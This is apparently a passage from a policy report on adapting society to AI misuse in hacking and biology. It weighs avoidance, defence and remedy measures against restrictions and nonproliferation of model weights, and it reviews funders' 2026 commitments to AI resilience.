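A DNA supplier can refuse a suspicious order whether or not the customer has a dangerous AI model. Many other protective measures also keep working after a model's weights are public, but they require a lot of work from people outside the AI industry, such as hospital managers, grid engineers and legislators. Downloadable models have recently trailed closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months. Some protective measures can be completed in that time, but others have to start long before anyone has seen the capability.

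### Protecting a power grid in three ways

Bernardi and colleagues distinguish three types of adaptation. Avoidance makes a harmful use of AI harder or riskier to attempt, defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage afterwards.

An attack on a power supplier shows how the three fit together. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how attackers could take over internet-connected thermostats and make them switch on and off every few minutes. The power surges could burn out transformers, which can take years to replace. Suppose terrorists try this with an AI model's help, and a hospital is among the buildings that would lose power. Most of the measures below come from Bernardi and colleagues' list for attacks on critical infrastructure.

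| Type | Measures against this attack | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Agreements between countries to trace and prosecute attackers; better detection of intruders | Police, courts and intelligence agencies |
| Defence | AI tools that find and repair flaws in thermostats and grid software; shared warnings | Manufacturers and power companies |
| Remedy | Backup power for the hospital; rehearsals for restarting the grid; spare transformers; compensation | Hospitals, power companies, insurers and governments |

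Remedies can work fast if people have prepared them. In December 2015, hackers who did not use AI cut power to parts of Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours by operating switches by hand. A power company that had removed its manual controls, or lost the staff who knew how to use them, would have taken longer. Spare transformers, too, help only if someone has bought them beforehand.

The three types are most useful together, because if one fails the others still limit the damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 groups a year would attempt such an attack and that each success would do $100 million of damage, for a total of $2 billion. If avoidance deters five groups, defence stops four-fifths of the other attempts and remedies halve the damage from each success, the total falls to $150 million. If the defences then failed completely, it would rise to $750 million. If a single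 restriction had cut the damage to $150 million instead, its failure would return the total to $2 billion.

That comparison makes adaptation look slightly better than it is, because its layers can fail together. A model good enough to get through the power company's defences may also be good at avoiding detection, and if the blackout lasts long enough, the hospital's generator will run out of fuel.

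### The adaptation cycle

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle. People first identify and assess a risk, then compare possible responses, then carry out the best ones and measure whether they worked. They use the results in the next round. For the hospital, the first step might be a test showing that a new model can break into networks like its own. The second would be to compare replacing old equipment with isolating it from the internet. The third would include cutting the mains supply on purpose to see whether the generator carries the load.

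In AI hacking, the first step has gone best so far. AISI and CAISI test new models within weeks, and laboratories test their own before release. The third step has gone worst, judging by how few flaws in Anthropic's public ledger were marked as fixed.

Bernardi and colleagues give three reasons why people may fail to act on a risk they understand. The people who must act may not know what to do, their institutions may lack money or technical skill, or several countries may have to act together. Governments took decades to bring in measures against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. The causes of harm from AI are often less direct than those of harm from smoking, which also makes it harder to measure whether a response has worked. If break-ins at hospitals fall, investigators may not know whether the new defences worked or the attackers chose other targets.

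### How long adaptation takes in practice

The table compares completed or typical times with the four- to seven-month lag for hacking.

| Measure | Time | Would it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Browser security fixes | Firefox and Chrome send out updates every week | Yes |
| Windows updates in a well-managed office | 11 days to a forced restart | Yes |
| COVID-19 vaccine | Just under 11 months from the published genetic sequence to Britain's authorisation of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | No |
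| US removal rule for intimate images | About three years from the school cases of 2023 to enforcement in May 2026 | No |
| Replacing damaged transformers | Sometimes years | Only with spares |
| Patching critical infrastructure | Sometimes years or decades | No |
| Removing export-grade encryption from web servers | Unfinished after 15 years | No |

A measure can be completed in time when one supplier can change a product for all its users at once, but usually not when technicians have to visit each site or legislators have to agree. The speed varied in the encryption example, where some administrators removed the weak mode within days of the FREAK announcement and others didn't.

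Hendrycks and colleagues give three reasons why infrastructure stays unpatched: the system can't stop running, the software's maker has gone out of business, or other equipment works only with the old version. More money for finding flaws would solve none of these. In the first case, a hospital could buy a second machine to use while it updates the first. In the other two, it may have to replace the equipment, which is slow, but it can often isolate the old equipment from the internet first. It could do this within a few months, which would make replacement less urgent.

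The time needed to develop a vaccine for a new pathogen runs from the outbreak rather than from the release of an AI model, because developers can't start until they know what the pathogen is. Delaying a model's spread still gives them time to prepare factories and general methods, and it allows work on protection that doesn't depend on the pathogen. Toner suggests stockpiles of protective equipment, broad-spectrum antiviral drugs and better disease monitoring, though she stresses that she isn't a biosecurity expert.

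Governments can restrict a company much faster than they can adapt. The June export order came three days after Anthropic released the models it covered. No government could have replaced the old software in its hospitals in that time, or even passed a budget to do so. This helps explain why officials turn to restrictions even when they expect them to lose their effect over time.

### Lasting restrictions or short delays

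Hendrycks and colleagues propose a three-part plan to permanently keep the most dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists and small hostile states, as governments have tried to do with nuclear material.

- **Chip security.** Sellers of advanced AI chips would need licences that name the buyer. Inspectors would check that the chips were still where the owner said, and the chips could switch themselves off if someone moved them to a forbidden country.
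- **Information security.** Laboratories would vet staff and let few people reach the weights. The aim is to stop terrorists and rogue employees, because shutting out the most capable states could take years and drive away foreign researchers.
- **Safeguards.** Developers would filter dangerous requests, check the identity of scientists who need unfiltered access and submit to government tests. They would also be partly liable by default if someone used their model to cause great harm.

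They would let a technology spread if it helps defenders more than attackers, and restrict it if it helps attackers more and could cause a catastrophe. They consider technology that favours attackers but does only local harm a debatable case. Under this rule, most ransomware would be debatable, while technology for engineering pandemics would clearly call for restriction.

A 2025 paper proposes an international ban on publishing the weights of models as capable as expert virologists. Some closed models already beat experts on virology tests at the time, and downloadable models have improved a great deal since. A ban based on written tests would therefore probably come too late. One based on how much a model helps people in a real laboratory might still be in time, but it would need better trials than anyone has yet run.

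Toner replies that such controls grow more invasive and less effective as a fixed level of ability gets cheaper to reach. She objects only to the aim of holding a capability back indefinitely, not to the three parts of the plan. She has found that many people who call for nonproliferation accept, when pressed, that it would last only a short time. They want to delay open releases by a year or two, prevent theft by China and give defenders a head start, and her own view is close to this. Some worry at least as much about AI escaping human control as about misuse, and a longer delay may make more sense for that danger.

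In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor add that nonproliferation is brittle, because a leak or a cheaper training method can defeat it suddenly. They also think it would leave society dependent on a few models, so a flaw in one could expose everyone who used it, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. The several layers in Hendrycks and colleagues' plan don't solve the problem of brittleness, because they all protect the same thing, and an attacker can get around them together once one capable developer publishes its weights. The point about dependence is weaker, because a popular open-weight model can also become a shared weakness.

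The two sides also disagree about who gains more from AI in computer security. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that tools for finding flaws have tended to favour defenders, who can run them on their own code before release. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers have the advantage against critical infrastructure, though they accept that frequently updated software such as Chrome can be more resilient. Evidence from 2026 suggests that both claims can be true of different systems, since Mozilla repaired hundreds of Firefox bugs in a month while owners of industrial equipment often could not install fixes.

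### Whether AI's surprises justify extraordinary measures

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026) raises a different weakness in the case for adaptation. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, he praises Narayanan and Kapoor's account of AI as a technology like electricity or the car, then asks what would follow if they were wrong. Unlike a car, an AI system that could improve itself might quickly develop abilities that nobody had planned for. Thompson cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's estimate of a 60% chance that AI will be able to improve itself by 2028.

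In their later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan quote Thompson's claim that treating AI as abnormal "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" to keep dangerous products off the market. They find his proposal vague about what those regulations would be. They describe an intervention as more extraordinary the more it acts before anyone has shown harm, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. The June order against Anthropic did all three to some degree. Officials acted as a precaution, the vetted defenders using Mythos 5 lost access, and there was no published standard for what would count as dangerous.

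If developers can't predict what their next model will be able to do, they have good reason to test it before release. This unpredictability also weakens plans for adaptation, because nobody can prepare a specific defence against an unknown ability. But it doesn't support a lasting restriction on any particular capability. Once a surprising ability has appeared in one model, other developers can match it at falling cost, just as they can match an expected one. Thompson's argument therefore best supports a pause at the frontier while testers find out what a model can do.

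Kapoor and Narayanan regard testing before release as a mild measure that could give defenders more time if done well, and say that limiting access to advanced models might help in the short run. But they object to relying on such limits. They cite a 1995 bill from Senator Dianne Feinstein whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information online. The version that became law covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime, so it punished a harmful use and left most of the information unrestricted.

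### Where adaptation may fail

**Governments may fail to carry out adaptation.** Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has a poor record on resilience. Adaptation requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and local governments to act on warnings, whereas the president can act alone to restrict a few companies. The US government distributed most of the N95 respirators in its national stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic. It still hadn't replaced them when COVID-19 arrived in 2020, although officials knew they needed replacing and had ten years to do it.

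A supporter of restriction could reasonably prefer a flawed policy that a government will carry out to a good one that it won't. This is a strong argument for a restriction that imposes little burden, but adaptation is still necessary, because a ministry that fails to prepare will be just as exposed when the restriction stops working. If officials restrict a model to gain time, they could say at the start which repairs the time is for and who will pay for them.

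**Defenders may be slow to adopt new tools.** The internet eventually became safer without a general ban on hacking tools, thanks to automatic testing, better updates and payments to people who reported flaws. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers were far ahead for a while, when worms caused billions of dollars in damage and 15-year-olds could knock major websites offline. They think earlier government help with security might have reduced the harm.

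**New dangers may arrive faster than people can respond.** Toner is pessimistic about a world in which several new kinds of misuse, economic disruption and a political crisis all come within a few years. Even steady progress could be too fast. If a new dangerous capability appeared every six months and each took 18 months to prepare for, a government would need to run three programmes at once. If it could run only one, it would finish two in three years, while six capabilities arrived. General measures, such as backup power and offline records in a hospital, help because they improve protection against many different attacks.

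**Some harms have no remedy.** Compensation can replace stolen money, but it can't bring back people who died in a blackout or a pandemic. A released pathogen can also spread by itself before anyone has a vaccine. Adaptation to harms like these has to rely almost entirely on avoidance and defence, and time gained through restriction is worth more. Hendrycks and colleagues' case is strongest for these harms, and Toner's support for limited delays partly addresses it.

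Some adaptation measures may also carry risks. Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups and think three of them would help whatever AI turns out to be like. These cover protecting institutions such as a free press, building technical expertise in government, and adopting measures such as early warning systems. The fourth group includes open model releases and wide access to AI for defence. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and recommend them only cautiously. A government can therefore invest in the other three groups before deciding whether open-weight models are too dangerous.

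### What funders had promised by late 2026

AI companies and the foundation linked to one of them made some of the largest public commitments.

| Funder | Commitment in 2026 | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Up to $100 million, plus $4 million | Credits for using its model; donations to open-source security groups |
| OpenAI | $1 billion | Subsidised access to its security tools, training, technical support and partnerships |
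| OpenAI Foundation | More than $130 million | Grants for AI resilience, still being completed when announced |

The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that OpenAI's programme would begin with American water utilities, electricity grid operators, state and local governments, community banks and nonprofits. Many of these are small defenders of the kind that Anthropic's early-access programme mostly missed. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes the $1 billion as a global commitment.

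The sums quoted for subsidised access aren't comparable with cash. A company can value the access at its normal price even if supplying it costs much less, and the subsidy may bring in future customers. A water utility with two computer technicians may also gain less from a powerful model than from someone who can help install the repairs. The money for training and technical support could therefore matter more than the nominally larger offer of access.

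Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* sets out the OpenAI Foundation's plans for work on biological threats, computer security, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Only the first two are mainly adaptation to the kinds of misuse discussed here. The foundation expects to spend $25 billion in the coming years on AI resilience and curing diseases, but that total doesn't show how much will go to resilience. The $130 million is about 0.5% of the $25 billion. According to OpenAI, the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over a year across all its work, including medicine, jobs and community programmes.

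Biology has received more specialised help. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offered vetted developers and US government partners access to a biology model for biodefence and pandemic preparedness. In August, Teraz.sk's *OpenAI podporí výskum proti zneužitiu AI na výrobu biologických zbraní* reported that the company would also support research on preventing the use of AI to make biological weapons.

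Results are much harder to find than promises. Mozilla's record month of repairs shows that early access can lead to completed repairs, but not how many attacks they prevented. The number of organisations with access would be a poor measure of the OpenAI programmes' success. A better measure would be how many water utilities had fixed their serious flaws six months after joining, compared with similar utilities that hadn't joined.

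Public spending on adaptation is hard to total because much of it falls within ordinary budgets for hospitals, power and public health. Bernardi and colleagues note that two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested early in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI tools for finding flaws to spread. But in 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan had still seen no concrete federal action, even on measures that both sides of the AI debate support. Their example of progress on cyber risks was a letter from members of Congress asking for better coordination.

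### Whether ending prevention pays for adaptation

Prevention and adaptation mostly draw on different budgets, although people often speak of moving resources from one to the other. A restriction on an AI model reduces its developer's sales and deprives honest users of a useful tool, while the government may pay only for a few officials to enforce it. Hospitals, power companies and taxpayers pay for adaptation.

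Suppose a restriction costs $300 million a year: $250 million in lost benefits to users, $45 million in company expenses and $5 million in public enforcement. Lifting it would make society $300 million a year better off, before counting any extra harm, but the government would have only $5 million more to spend on hospitals. The other $295 million would go to users and companies, who have no obligation to spend it on security.

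The relaxation of American encryption controls fits this pattern. When the Clinton administration announced in September 1999 that it would loosen the controls, it also proposed $80 million over four years for an FBI centre to help police with encrypted evidence. The money would have been new, not transferred from export licensing, and Congress never passed the bill that contained it. Companies gained new foreign sales, but nothing required them to help the police adapt.

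Climate finance often includes both spending on cutting emissions and spending on adaptation. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that 27% of it goes to adaptation, but we can't tell from that share whether a cut in one kind of spending has ever paid for an increase in the other.

A laboratory that stopped filtering a capability everyone could already download could assign the same engineers to helping defenders, and might free some of its computing budget. A government would probably have to raise the money for hospitals and utilities separately. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts, and a similar tax could pay for security work. The slowest repairs need to begin while the restriction is still in force, so the government would have to pay for both for a time.
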